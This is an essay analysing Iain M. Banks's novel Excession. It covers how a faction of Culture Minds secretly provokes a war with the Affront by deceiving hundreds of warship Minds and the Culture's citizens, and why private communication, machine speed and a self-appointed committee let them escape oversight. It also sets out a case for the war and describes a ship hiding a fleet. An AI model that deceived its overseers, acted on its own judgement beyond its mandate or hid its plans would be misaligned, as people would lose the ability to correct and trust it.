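# Iain M. Banks's Excession: the Minds' conspiracy and the outside context problem

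## The novel, the Culture and its Minds

*Excession* is a science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, published by Orbit in London in 1996. It is set in and around the Culture, an interstellar society without scarcity or money. In practice, superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture. When an artefact that they can neither probe nor explain appears near the edge of the Culture's space, the Minds have to decide how to respond, and a few of them secretly use the crisis to bring on a war with a cruel neighbouring civilisation, the Affront. Banks coined the phrase "outside context problem" in this book for events like the artefact's appearance, and writers on strategy and on the risks of AI have since borrowed it.

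Banks (1954–2013) published mainstream novels as Iain Banks, starting with *The Wasp Factory* in 1984, and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Banks, Iain M* treats the split as a marketing device that has mostly got in the way of understanding him. His Culture books are space opera, the old pulp form of starships and galactic wars. Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, recalls that serious writers of the mid-1980s regarded the form as an embarrassment, and argues that Banks took it up because its scale left room for ideas. There are ten Culture books, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), and each tells a separate story. *Excession* is the fifth, and was the first Culture novel in the six years since *Use of Weapons* (1990).

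### The Culture

Two years before *Excession* came out, Banks wrote *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), a background essay on the series that his friend and fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted to the internet. It describes a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species whose space-dwelling members formed a loose federation about nine thousand years before. Most of its some thirty trillion people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial habitats about three million kilometres across, and hardly any live on planets. The stories Banks had written by then are set between about 1300 and 2100 AD, so a "human" in these books is a member of one of the founding species, not a descendant of ours.

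Nobody in the Culture has to work. Banks specifies that the machines that do the manufacturing are too simple to be conscious, because he wants a society that exploits neither people nor AIs. The Culture has manners instead of laws. If you behave badly, people stop inviting you to parties. A murderer gets an offer of treatment, and a drone follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

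The essay explains why the Culture has so little government. On a planet, a state can surround a rebellious region and starve it out. A self-sufficient ship or habitat is much harder to control, and an attack severe enough to subdue it would probably destroy whatever made it worth having. Banks concludes that states and corporations as we know them would not last long in space, and that "socialism within, anarchy without" would replace them, with close cooperation inside each ship and loose relations between ships.

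The Culture still has politics of a kind. Anyone may call a vote on anything, and every human or machine affected by the outcome may vote. But a machine usually carries out the decision and monitors it, typically the Hub, the AI at the centre of an Orbital. Humans serve by rota, more as liaison officers than as an executive. On ships, votes count for even less, and the power lies with the ship itself. Banks jokes that even the most arrogant craft "at least pretend to listen" when their guests propose a detour to look at a supernova.

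### Minds, ships, drones and humans

A Mind is an AI far beyond human intelligence, and the Culture counts it as a person and a citizen. It does most of its thinking in hyperspace, where, in Banks's invented physics, light travels faster, so computers can run faster. Every Culture starship has a Mind. The essay compares a Mind in its ship to a brain in a body, where the Mind is the important part and the rest is life support and transport. Ships in these books therefore have no captains, and "the ship decided" means its Mind decided.

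Banks returned to the comparison in an email interview with the scholar Jude Roberts (2014), conducted in 2010 for her doctorate on the series. He said that bodies do matter, because a Mind without a ship, or something like one, is as helpless as a person without a body. But he thought personal identity goes with the information. If medicine regrew your leg, you would still be you, but if it regrew your brain without the information the old one held, you would be someone else. He thought the same of a Mind and its ship.

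The largest ships important to the story are the General Systems Vehicles, or GSVs, which are kilometres long and carry millions of inhabitants. Each holds everything the Culture knows and, given raw material, can make anything the Culture can make. Banks credits a GSV with at least the abilities of a large state, and arguably those of a whole planet. Much in *Excession* follows from this, because a Mind of this class can build what it likes without help and needs very little permission from anyone.

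Drones are the smaller AIs, individual machines of roughly human intelligence that don't try to look human. Joseph Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, places them between people and Minds in intellect and notes that all three have equal standing as citizens. But no starship needs humans or drones to run it, and the essay describes their status aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

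For nearly all of the Culture's history, other AIs have designed the Minds, within parameters that Banks calls very broad. A Culture AI wants to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and it enjoys its own thinking. Banks doesn't list concern for humans, although he takes it as settled in the essay that the AIs cooperate with them. He also allows that the design process sometimes goes wrong and produces a small number of antisocial or power-hungry AIs. If someone notices the problem, the Culture offers these AIs a choice of cooperative redesign, a reduced role, or exile under constraints.

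### Contact, Special Circumstances and the Eccentrics

Contact is the part of the Culture that finds other civilisations, studies them and, where it thinks this prudent, deals with them. The GSVs belong to it. It is a small part of the Culture, and Banks says it is no more typical of the whole than an army is of a peaceful country. The Culture's people lack nothing but still want to feel useful, and Contact's good works let them feel so vicariously. According to Norman, Contact grew out of earlier military organisations and still does the Culture's fighting.

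Special Circumstances is Contact's covert arm. It handles difficult cases, especially those in which the Culture means to change the course of another society, and often hires outside mercenaries to do the work. In a sense, the whole series started with the need for such an organization. Banks told Roberts that he had been getting ready to write *Use of Weapons*, had a formidable soldier for a hero, and wanted him to work for the good guys. He therefore needed a society "basically on the side of the angels" that would still use such a man for its dirty work. He also decided that the Culture had to be able to prove statistically, rather than just assert, that its interference generally did good.

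In a later novel, *Look to Windward*, a Culture intervention sets off a civil war, and Roberts asked Banks whether this showed that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks thought it showed only that nobody gets it right every time, even with good figures and the best intentions. He said the Culture admits the mistake and adds the lesson to its statistics, which makes the next intervention more cautious. This is a reasonable defence of an institution that reports its failures, but a weaker defence of the conspirators in *Excession*, who reach their own judgement about the Affront and keep it from the rest of the Culture.

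Some Minds, called Eccentrics, have withdrawn from the Culture's ordinary life, and by custom the others leave them alone. The most important Eccentric in the novel is the Sleeper Service, a GSV that separated from the Culture proper forty years before the story begins, according to HiLobrow's *Best 1996 Adventures (9)*. It carries people who have chosen to spend years or centuries in suspended animation, and it passes the time by arranging their bodies into tableaux of historical battles.

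### A novel about the machines

In the earlier books the Minds mostly stay in the background. They make the utopia possible and have silly names, but the plot usually follows a human at the Culture's edges. The science fiction blog The Wertzone observes that Banks had developed the Minds little before *Excession*, which focuses on several groups of them working at cross-purposes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction goes further, calling the ship Minds "the true Culture", with humans filling the foreground while the Minds make the large decisions.

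Banks tells much of the story through the Minds' messages to one another. Each message opens with a technical header that gives its sender, recipient and grade of encryption. The ships gossip, bicker, flatter and stall, and a narrator seldom tells the reader who is lying. For long stretches the reader knows a given ship only by what it chooses to write, which is also how most of the other ships know it. This makes the book hard to read at first, but it works well for a story about a conspiracy, because the reader has to work it out from the correspondence, as the suspicious Minds do.

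The conspiracy takes some effort to reconcile with the rest of the series. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that the Culture has no secret masters and no conspiracies to keep power by controlling limited resources. The claim about resources still holds in *Excession*, because the conspirators already have all the wealth and territory they could want. They object to the Affront on moral grounds.

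The plot has three strands. In the first, a black sphere, the Excession of the title, appears in a remote region of space, and an informal group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the Culture's response. In the second, the Affront, an expanding species that practises cruelty as a way of life, sees a chance to seize the sphere and goes to war with the Culture, which is far stronger. The third concerns a failed love affair. Dajeil Gelian has spent forty years alone aboard the ship Sleeper Service with her pregnancy suspended, and the ship wants her former lover, the diplomat Byr Genar-Hofoen, to come and face her.

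Critics disagreed about the novel. Kirkus Reviews (1996) found it brilliantly inventive "but a mess", and complained that chattering spaceships with splendid names didn't make up for "the absence of real characters". Publishers Weekly's review, *Excession* (1996), praised the same chatter as proof that one needn't be flesh and blood to be neurotic or thin-skinned. The reviews differ over what counts as a character. The ships have temperaments, friendships and long grudges, but for much of the book they do little except send messages, and readers who want scenes between people will side with Kirkus. According to Spufford, who ranks the book among the very best of the series, the novelist Nick Hornby gave up on it in comic despair.

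*Excession* did better with awards than with Kirkus. It won the British Science Fiction Association's award for the best novel of 1996. *Excession, by Iain M. Banks*, on the blog From the Heart of Europe, lists the books it beat, including Kim Stanley Robinson's *Blue Mars*, Bruce Sterling's *Holy Fire* and MacLeod's *The Stone Canal*. The Science Fiction Awards Database's list *Iain M Banks Titles* also records two foreign wins in 1998, the Kurd Lasswitz prize in Germany and the Italia award, and thirteenth place among science fiction novels in the 1997 Locus awards.

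### What Banks thought about real AI

Banks did not offer the Culture as a forecast, and the first thing he says about it in his essay is that it doesn't exist. He did hold views about actual machines, though. He treated faster-than-light travel as a convenience of the stories, whereas he considered artificial intelligence "probably inevitable", provided humanity didn't destroy itself first.

He thought there were three arguments against its possibility. The first is that living things depend on some field or influence that nothing else can reproduce, which he called neither impossible nor likely. The second is that consciousness resides in a supernatural soul, which as an atheist he thought equally improbable. The third is that matter cannot become self-aware, and he left his self-aware readers to spot the problem with that. This last reply is too quick, because someone who holds the first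 or second view will deny that readers are only matter, but it does work against anyone who accepts that they are.

By 2010 Banks had lost patience with the question of whether AI was possible. He told Roberts that it was inevitable barring catastrophes, and he compared those who debated its possibility to the engineers who had once claimed to prove that no rocket could lift its own weight into orbit, because they hadn't thought of building it in stages. He called debates about what AIs would be like premature and too speculative to be of much use, though probably worth having as preparation.

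Banks had joined that second debate himself in the 1994 essay, where he conceded that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers. If they didn't refuse, he thought it quite possible that they would agree to further the aims of the civilisation that produced them, and he noted in passing that their designers might be able to improve the odds. He also took up the fear of a machine that copies itself until the universe contains nothing else. He argued that an AI would find that idea mad and, worse, boring, because interest comes from the unknown and a uniform universe would have nothing unknown left. This is a good account of the Minds, whom he had stipulated to be curious, but it doesn't carry over to a machine built with other goals. Banks gives no reason why every advanced AI must value novelty.

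Banks's hopes were more guarded than the novels might suggest. He told Roberts that humanity might muddle through into utopia, possibly by inventing AIs "smarter and more decent than we are", which would at least give us some perspective on ourselves. In 1996 the interviewer Chris Mitchell asked him whether the Culture works only because its machines save people from themselves, and Banks answered "Not entirely, no." He said that humanity could find its own salvation and didn't necessarily have to rely on machines, and that it would be a bit sad if they turned out to be our only real form of progress.

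In the same conversation, however, he doubted that people could ever become the Culture, whose citizens had altered their own genes to make themselves relatively sane. Fourteen years later he told Roberts that humans as they are now are essentially incapable of even a modest utopia, one that does the best it can for everyone with whatever it has. He said he would love someone to prove him wrong, but that if he were a betting man he would bet on the cynics.

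## How the conspirators start a war

Banks tells the story of the conspiracy out of order. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, the novel jumps in time without notice whenever the viewpoint changes, so readers can't easily tell until the climax which side is ahead and which is reacting. The critic Abigail Nussbaum, who discusses the novel partly as a spy story, wrote on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money that after her first reading she felt she hadn't fully grasped its purpose.

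Rogue Minds inside the Culture initiate the plot that starts the war, and the Affront are their dupes. TV Tropes' page on the novel gives this account, but in the review *Excession by Iain M. Banks – A Culture Novel*, on the site SciFi Mind, the Affront initiate the plot with a disgruntled Culture ship. Banks shows us the private thoughts of that ship, a warship called the Attitude Adjuster, which loathes the Affront and has no reason to want them to win.

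### Why some Minds wanted a war

The Affront are cruel to the species they have conquered and to their own females and junior males. Almost as soon as they understood genetic engineering, they altered their females to feel only pain and fear during sex. Other species called them the Affront as a rebuke, but they took it as a compliment and adopted the name. They are also loud, hospitable and funny, and many outsiders who know what they do like them anyway. The diplomat Genar-Hofoen likes them so much that he ends the book in an Affronter's body.

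The Culture had long seen the Affront as a problem, but not one that required a war. The blog SelfAwarePatterns describes the Culture's policy as containing the Affront and trying to develop them, and says they were chafing under the restrictions. Still, the Affront wanted cordial relations and, as far as anyone could tell, were not planning to betray the Culture. If the Culture had struck first, even to rescue the Affront's victims, other civilisations would have seen it as the aggressor. A Mind that wanted to stop the Affront by force therefore needed the Affront to attack the Culture.

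The Attitude Adjuster's thoughts, which TV Tropes reproduces, show why some Minds had given up on the official policy. In the ship's view, the Affronters, commonly seen as decent fellows with a few bad habits, "gloried, first and foremost, in their cruelty. Their cruelty was the point." It considers their charm partly a happy accident and partly an act, like that of a child who has found that a sweet smile will excuse almost anything. Patient development makes sense if the Affront might outgrow their cruelty, but if they live for it, wealth and education will give them no reason to stop, and containment only changes where the suffering takes place.

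A reader reviewing the novel on Worlds Without End guesses in hindsight that the Minds feared the Affront's values would contaminate the Culture in the long run. This less generous explanation would make the conspirators' motive partly self-protective, but in this passage the Attitude Adjuster complains about what the Affront do to others.

### The conspirators, the gang and the sceptics

The Culture has no government to call on in an emergency, and even Contact has no formal ranks. According to *Mind Incident Group*, an article in the Culture Wiki, a fan encyclopedia of the series, a Mind that notices a possible crisis starts a quiet conversation with a few like-minded others. They bring in more Minds as the crisis grows, and eventually the group gets a coordinator and begins to ask for ships and supplies. A conspiracy could start the same way, with a few Minds who agree with one another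 talking in private.

The Interesting Times Gang's first coordinator, chosen at random, was a GSV called the Wisdom Like Silence, but the other members threw it out for being boring. They brought in several famous old Minds, some of which the Culture had thought lost, including the Different Tan, the Limivorous, the Full Refund and the Shoot Them Later. Another of these, the Not Invented Here, became the new coordinator. This put a small circle of old acquaintances in charge just as the Culture was deciding what to do, which helped anyone who wanted to influence the decision.

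The gang and the conspiracy overlap but are not the same. *Review of Excession*, at Kara.Reviews, describes the conspirators as a faction within the larger group of ships debating what to do about the artefact. That fits the plot best, because the Shoot Them Later belonged to the gang and was also one of the Minds that suspected a conspiracy. HiLobrow goes further and attributes the scheme against the Affront to Special Circumstances itself, which runs a similar one in *The Player of Games* (1988) when it sends a champion game player to help bring down a cruel empire. Some of the conspirators have ties to Special Circumstances, but a few Minds with the right contacts could have carried out the plot without the whole organisation knowing.

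The Attitude Adjuster's part in the conspiracy is the easiest to follow, because the ship does the dirty work and Banks narrates its thoughts. It knows what the war is for and who has been lied to. Banks shows the planners less directly, through the same guarded messages as everyone else.

The Shoot Them Later and the Serious Callers Only, two Minds that correspond privately, worry that some of their colleagues are plotting something, but for much of the book they can't say what. Kirkus Reviews describes Minds that suspect other Minds of conspiring, "but to what end?" The two Minds know that if they are right, some of the Minds they might warn are part of the conspiracy. A third Mind, the GSV Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival, openly objects to its colleagues' behaviour over the artefact.

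### The bait

The Affront knew how much stronger the Culture was. To make them attack, the conspirators had to offer them a prize worth the risk and some reason to think they could win it.

The prize was the Excession, which had appeared near a remote star called Esperi. The Culture clearly wanted it and didn't understand it. A weaker power that gained control of it might not stay weaker for long.

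Nobody had foreseen the Excession's arrival, so the conspirators can't have built their original plan around it. But the rest of the scheme took time to prepare. They had to find Affronters who were willing to go to war, whom TV Tropes describes as a splinter group, choose a store of warships that they could take by surprise, and have a Culture ship ready to betray it. This suggests that they had long been preparing to provoke a war and that the crisis gave them their chance. Kara.Reviews likewise describes the faction using the distraction to bring about a "compassionate war".

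A reader who posts as J-Sun, in the forum thread *Excession [Spoilers]*, compares the scheme to the prelude to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Shortly before the invasion, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that her government took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait, and some people later read her words as an invitation. The comparison captures the idea of luring a brute into an attack in order to punish him for it, but it understates what the conspirators did, because they also gave the Affront the weapons.

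### Pittance

The weapons came from Pittance, a lump of iron about two hundred kilometres across that drifted between the stars, the remnant of a planet's core knocked loose more than four billion years earlier. The Culture hid a reserve of warships there after the Idiran War, a huge conflict with a religious empire centuries before the novel. A Mind designed for a quiet life ran the base. According to the Culture Wiki, engineers hollowed Pittance into enormous halls and parked the ships there in rows of sixty-four. They fitted it with concealed weapons and surrounded it with a cloud of tiny dark sentry devices that could destroy intruders.

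Gestra Ishmethit was the only human living at Pittance. He couldn't bear company, had refused treatment that would have made him more sociable, and had spent a hundred and fifty years there building model sailing ships.

The conspirators' plan for Pittance had three steps:

1. The Attitude Adjuster helped a party of Affronters take the store and its defences. The Affronters killed Gestra. Just before he died, the Attitude Adjuster saved his mind-state, a complete copy of his personality and memories, which suggests that it had not stopped caring about the people it was betraying.
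2. The Attitude Adjuster woke the stored warships. There were 384 of them, each with its own Mind, and it deceived them about whom they were serving. Affronters went aboard some of them as crew.
3. The fleet set off in waves towards the Excession, to claim it for the Affront.

From the outside, the Affront looked like a brutal neighbour that had raided a Culture arsenal, murdered its keeper and gone to war, as the conspirators intended. Kirkus describes the theft in much the same way, as something the Affront did while the Culture was looking elsewhere. The Culture could now fight back without being the aggressor, and once it had won, it could make the Affront end its brutality.

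The Affront would not have gone to war with ships that didn't work, so the conspirators had to give working warships to the people whose cruelty they wanted to end.

### How the plot came out

A warship called the Killing Time found out first. The Culture Wiki's *Killing Time* says that the ship sent a small craft ahead to check on Pittance, and that the store's defences, which the Affront and the Attitude Adjuster now controlled, destroyed it. The Killing Time realised it had nearly flown into a trap and left at once to spread the word. The sceptical Minds now had much better evidence than before, because they knew that Pittance had fallen and that a Culture warship had helped to take it.

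The Killing Time then asked permission to take revenge. It expected to die and was looking forward to it. It transmitted its mind-state to the Shoot Them Later, so that a new ship could be born with its memories, and ran its engines close to destruction to catch the stolen fleet.

Banks narrates the battle from both sides. The Killing Time guessed that the traitor, the Attitude Adjuster, would be near the middle of the third wave, and dived in. It mostly passed up chances to destroy ships and instead searched them one by one with its effector, a device that reaches into another machine from a distance to read it or take it over. The Attitude Adjuster realised that the attacker was hunting for one ship, and told the five warships nearest to it to imitate its signature. The Killing Time seized one of these decoys and destroyed it, apparently by turning the decoy's engines against its own Mind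 and then hitting it with warheads.

The Attitude Adjuster then ordered the whole fleet to imitate it, but too late. The next ship the Killing Time examined was still halfway through changing its signature. The Killing Time dismissed it almost immediately and then found the Attitude Adjuster.

According to the Culture Wiki, it demanded the names of the other conspirators, recovered Gestra's mind-state, and tried without success to make the Attitude Adjuster call off the attack. Finally, it made the ship face its doubts and its responsibility for a gigadeath crime, the Culture's term for a crime that kills billions. Overcome by guilt, the Attitude Adjuster killed itself by turning its engine fields on its own Mind. The whole engagement, including the interrogation and the suicide, took eleven microseconds.

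The Killing Time's motives were mixed. Shortly before the end, the Attitude Adjuster thought its attacker was acting out of wounded pride and probably without the approval of its peers. A traitor had reason to prefer that explanation, but the Killing Time's conduct supports the part about pride. It could have done far more damage to the fleet if it hadn't spent its time looking for the ship that had tricked it. That ship was also the one best able to name the other conspirators, so finding it would serve the investigation as well as the grudge.

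### What the war cost

The stolen fleet was still on its way to the Excession, where the Sleeper Service was waiting for it. During its forty years away, the supposed Eccentric had secretly worked for Special Circumstances and built more than 80,000 warships, over two hundred for each ship in the store at Pittance. The conspirators had planned a war that the Culture would win, but they had not planned for the Sleeper Service's fleet.

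The Sleeper Service released its fleet, and the Excession responded by sending a wave of destructive energy at the ship. The ship saved itself by transmitting a copy of its mind-state into the Excession. The wave stopped, and the Excession disappeared. The Affront had nothing left to fight over and no chance of winning, and they were soon out of the war.

Far fewer died than in a gigadeath crime. Gestra was murdered at Pittance, but his mind-state survived. It passed from the Attitude Adjuster to the Killing Time and then to the Sleeper Service, which, according to the Culture Wiki, gave him a new body and let him return to his models and his solitude. Besides the Attitude Adjuster, the Killing Time's attack killed at least five of the stolen warships, which had done nothing except believe what another Culture ship told them. Affronters died as well. One captain, unable to live with defeat,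 chose such a painful way to kill himself that a Culture ship, the Heavy Messing, ended his life out of mercy.

The war did not help the Affront's victims, because the Culture left the Affront more or less as they had been before it. Helping those victims was the one result that might have excused the conspirators. The Culture also lost its chance to learn what the Excession was, which Kara.Reviews blames on the faction that couldn't resist playing political games.

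The surviving conspirators' fate is less clear. TV Tropes says only that they are "apparently punished", which may have meant no more than the redesign, reduced role or exile that the Culture offers any AI that goes wrong. Kara.Reviews finds it remarkable that the Culture survived its warships firing on one another, and suspects that a human empire would have torn itself apart.

### The case for the war

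The conspirators' argument for war is better than their results. At its strongest, it starts from the fact that leaving the Affront alone also has victims. Female Affronters never agreed to the alteration that makes sex a torment to them, nor did conquered species agree to be hunted. Each year of containment adds to their suffering, and the Culture bears some of the blame because it could stop it.

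Suppose a war would kill a million people, and Affront rule ruins a million lives every year. The war would then prevent more harm than it caused if it ended that rule more than a year early. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of working, it would have to end the rule more than ten years early, which still isn't long for a civilisation that had tried being patient for generations. These numbers are invented, but they show why the Attitude Adjuster's view of the Affront matters so much. The war would achieve little if the cruelty was going to fade within a few years anyway, but the cruelty might last for centuries if it is the purpose of Affront society.

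The Culture can hardly object in principle, since it routinely interferes in other societies and has Special Circumstances to handle the work that requires deception. The conspirators could say that they had only applied the Culture's usual reasoning to a case where politeness had kept it from acting.

### What the other Minds held against it

The Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival makes the sharpest complaint. It says that as soon as something unique appeared, the Minds scrambled to possess it, hide it from everyone else and plan a pre-emptive war around it. It compares them to old kings lusting after gold, behaviour the Minds had always considered beneath them.

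The conspirators wanted to stop the Affront and used the artefact mainly as a lure, so it would be unfair to accuse them of greed. But their argument is somewhat weakened because they were already looking for a reason to start a war when the artefact appeared, and they treated it as one. A Mind that badly wants a particular outcome will tend to find that the evidence favours it. Intelligence offers little protection against this, because a cleverer Mind can produce a better justification.

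The Killing Time's objection is more personal. It hates the Attitude Adjuster for deceiving a fellow warship. This is more than vanity, because the conspirators woke hundreds of Minds in the ship store, lied to them, and sent them to fight their own side. Those Minds would have had good reason to refuse if they had known the truth. The conspirators also denied everyone else in the Culture their right to vote on the war.

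I would be careful about treating the Attitude Adjuster's suicide as proof that its cause was wrong, because an enemy had broken into its mind. According to the Culture Wiki, the Killing Time forced it to confront feelings it already had, while according to TV Tropes, the Killing Time took control of its mind and made it conclude that it was beyond redemption. The guilt was at least its own in the first account, but if the second is right, we can learn about as little from its suicide as from a confession under torture.

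The strongest objection to the conspirators' plan, regardless of anyone's guilt, is that they should have chosen different bait. They had accounted for a war between the Culture and the Affront, which they had good reason to expect the Culture to win. But they had sent a stolen battle fleet towards the Excession, which none of them understood, and they had no way to estimate what it would do when the fleet arrived. The Excession very nearly destroyed the Sleeper Service.

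## Why humans and most Minds did not know

The conspirators hid their plan from some thirty trillion people and nearly all of the other Minds without needing any special technology. They sent each other private messages, in a society that regards searching someone else's mind as close to unforgivable. The difference in speed between machines and people, which readers tend to notice first, explains less of the secrecy than one might expect.

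### How fast the Minds think

*The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) collects the novel's passages on how fast machines think. A drone needs 1.853 seconds to check all its systems, scan its surroundings, review its situation and reflect on it at some length. A month feels to a drone "like a sequence of life sentences". Minds, which are far more powerful machines, are faster still. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, and in that time the Killing Time could have fought its eleven-microsecond battle roughly eighteen thousand times.

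No human could have supervised that battle, but the plot that led to it moved much more slowly because the Minds were light years apart and had to write to one another. Fetlińska describes a custom called Fleeting, in which ships tired of exchanging "the equivalent of letters" fly close together for a while to have a proper conversation. The correspondence about the Excession lasted long enough for a human diplomat to travel between the stars, and a reader of the novel gets through the important messages in a few evenings. People in the Culture would have had time to read the messages too, but nobody showed them.

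Speed matters more for what people could have done with the messages if they had received them. The Minds gather and analyse information on a scale no brain can manage, and, as Fetlińska says, the human characters can only refer to the results. If citizens had demanded a full account of the Interesting Times Gang's activities, a Mind would have had to compile it, and they couldn't have told an honest summary from one that left something out. They could have asked another Mind to check, but they would have needed to know which Mind to trust. Even the Shoot Them Later and the Serious Callers Only, who were Minds themselves, had trouble knowing that.

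### Private letters

Dragonmount's *Book Review* describes the ships' messages as somewhere between a telegram and an email. Some are broadcast openly, while others are encrypted and sent by tight beam to a single recipient. The Minds have no common meeting place or shared record of their conversations, so each ship's understanding of the crisis depends on who has written to it. A conspirator could tell two colleagues different things, and they would find out only if they compared messages.

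An encrypted message was not suspicious in itself. In a passage that Fetlińska quotes, Banks contrasts the "little schemes and plots" of humans, mostly practical jokes and unhappy love affairs, with those of the Minds, who hide the discovery of entire civilisations from one another or try to change the course of a developed society. If respectable Minds do this routinely, a Mind that notices a colleague being secretive has little reason to suspect anything unusual.

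Most Minds were also preoccupied. They can learn a great deal about what is happening outside, but only if they want to look, and they spend much of their spare time in what they call Infinite Fun, inventing universes with different physical laws and living in them. Banks warns that a Mind can become so absorbed in this that it forgets base reality exists.

The conspirators didn't have to break the Culture's principle of openness to keep their secret. Norman quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* that describes an enormous public store of facts, theories and artworks. According to the passage, the Culture "had theoretical total freedom of information", but consciousness was private. Anybody may consult a Hub's memory banks, because they are an unconscious system. A Mind's own memory is part of the Mind, and is as sacrosanct as the contents of a human brain. A Mind can therefore keep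 a plan secret by storing it only in its own memory.

Norman also cites the critic Farah Mendlesohn, who argues that information is the only "currency" the Culture values. When everyone can have any material thing they want, one of the few remaining advantages is knowing something others don't. This helps to explain how a handful of Minds could have so much power over their equals.

The same habits hindered anyone investigating. The quickest way to find something out in the Culture is to search the databases or ask another Mind, but neither method is very private. When an inquiry has to stay secret, Banks writes, "things had to be done the slow way, the messy way, the physical way." Fetlińska takes this as a sign that living bodies are still useful. Sceptical Minds who didn't want to alert their suspects also had to give up much of the speed that made them formidable.

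### A committee that appointed itself

The Interesting Times Gang was a few well-connected Minds at the Culture's centre who wrote to one another. In the words of SciFi Mind, they "take it upon themselves" to deal with the Excession. Nobody elected them, and they had no term of office and no duty to report. The reviewer Russ Allbery points out that this is the first Culture book set at the Culture's centre instead of around its edges, so readers see far more of its politics.

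The Culture can be very democratic about smaller matters. Norman describes an episode in *Look to Windward* in which a citizen wants to run cable cars across a wilderness on his Orbital. The Hub won't build the line for him, but it lends him design time and manufacturing capacity, and he starts building with some volunteers. A group calling itself the Preservationeers objects and starts undoing the work. The Hub intervenes, and a long series of votes follows, including votes on who can vote. He is finally allowed to finish his line, provided he never builds another one anywhere else.

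The citizens of an Orbital voted repeatedly about some pylons, but nobody in the Culture got to vote on whether to provoke a war. I think this is because people could see the pylons, but they couldn't call a vote on a plan they didn't know about.

Scholars have argued about what kind of political system the Culture has. Norman cites Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and James Heilman, who call it a perfect liberal utopia, and Chris Brown, who calls it a liberal anarchic one and recalls an old Marxist saying that anarchism is liberalism without a police force. Norman himself thinks that the Minds perform some of the functions of a state, but minimally and case by case, when a dispute comes up. Alan Jacobs is blunter in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, where he says that the Minds govern the Culture's worlds. On any of these readings, the Culture has no equivalent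 of a police force to investigate reported crimes, so the sceptical Minds had nowhere to report one.

In *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, Rumpala (2012) compares the series with anarchist thought. He finds many correspondences, but argues that the problems the novels raise in a way go beyond the various anarchist traditions. *Excession* supports his argument. Anarchists have mostly worried about rulers who hold power through property, law or force. The Minds own hardly anything and have no legal authority over anyone, but people depend on them to do nearly all the work of running society, and abolishing an office would not end that dependence.

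No human institution has the power to inspect a Mind; Minds supervise humans. The philosopher Joseph Heath's *Why the Culture Wins* (Sci Phi Journal, 2017) uses the drone that follows a murderer around as an example of how technology can change a society's institutions, because a society that can assign a machine to watch an offender at all times hardly needs a criminal justice system. This works on human offenders because the drone is more capable than the person it watches. Only another Mind could watch a Mind this way, and the Culture assigns one only after it has discovered an offence.

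### The Grey Area

Thought and memory are practically the only private property the Culture recognises. Banks calls it "the ultimate in bad manners even to think about trying to read" another mind, and the rule protects both humans and machines.

One ship, the Grey Area, breaks the taboo against reading minds. It searches living brains for memories of atrocities to find people who committed them and escaped punishment. According to TV Tropes, it makes a retired soldier who took part in a genocide live through the death of one of his victims, which for him lasts days. He wakes in his own bedroom, finds that only seconds have passed, and then has to die another victim's death. This goes on until his hearts give out.

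The other ships despise the Grey Area and call it "Meatfucker". Some of them argue over whether it still belongs to the Culture, but none of them stops it.

The other Minds hold this against the ship so strongly, even though its victims include mass murderers, because the act is so easy. A Mind can read or edit a human brain with almost no effort, and the human has no defence, so Minds regard doing it much as we regard bestiality. People in the Culture are safe from it only because the Minds hold back. If Minds made exceptions whenever the cause was good enough, nobody could be sure that their thoughts were still private, or even still their own. I find this a convincing argument for a rule with no exceptions, at least when a Mind is reading a human.

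The rule against reading brains helps the conspirators in *Excession*. The Affronters who raided Pittance knew that a Culture ship was helping them, so a Mind willing to read one of their brains before the raid might have uncovered the treachery. But identifying the Minds who planned it required reading another Mind, which is much harder than reading a brain. The Killing Time managed this only by attacking the Attitude Adjuster, and by then the fleet had already left.

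Whether the Culture would have been safer without the taboo on reading minds depends on who would have done the reading. In an emergency, the Interesting Times Gang was the obvious body to authorise searches, and some of its members were conspirators. They would have had an accepted way to find out who suspected them. The Shoot Them Later and the Serious Callers Only could share their doubts because their thoughts were also private. Without that protection, the investigation might have ended before it began.

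A milder rule might allow searches of ships but not of the Minds inside them. Even this is awkward in the Culture, where a Mind thinks of its ship as its body and asking to look through the holds would be more like asking for a strip search than an audit.

### A fleet inside an Eccentric

A visitor could have discovered the Sleeper Service's secret without reading its thoughts, because the ship contained more than 80,000 warships. According to TV Tropes, they ranged from thousands of small craft to 512 Abominators, a class of heavy warship. If the Sleeper Service built them at a steady rate over its forty years away, it finished more than five a day.

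A GSV needs no suppliers, and this one had more than a hundred thousand cubic kilometres of internal space to build in. Fetlińska describes the fleet as remote-controlled, so the ship could build it without creating tens of thousands of new Minds who would have to keep the secret. The conspirators had a harder task at Pittance, because they had to deceive the Mind of every warship they stole.

The Sleeper Service's reputation as an Eccentric also helped hide its arsenal. It always asked passengers for permission before posing them in its tableaux as they slept, but it presumably did not ask whether they minded sleeping among weapons.

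The Culture had a GSV, the Yawning Angel, follow the Sleeper Service as what TV Tropes calls an "official/unofficial stalker". But the Yawning Angel watched only from outside, and it missed that the Sleeper Service was secretly turning much of its bulk into engine. When the Sleeper Service accelerated to about 233,000 times the speed of light, the Yawning Angel swore and could only wonder where it was going.

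Gizmodo's *Welcome to the Culture* calls the Sleeper Service a former Special Circumstances ship, but TV Tropes says that it still worked for Special Circumstances and was only pretending to be an Eccentric, "or at least, mostly pretending". The second account fits better, including the word "mostly", because an entirely obedient ship would not have set a condition for its help. It isn't clear how many others knew about the fleet. TV Tropes says that nobody in the galaxy had considered the possibility, which, taken literally, would mean that the ship built one of the Culture's great fleets on its own judgement. If Special Circumstances did order the fleet, the rest of the Culture still knew nothing about the decision.

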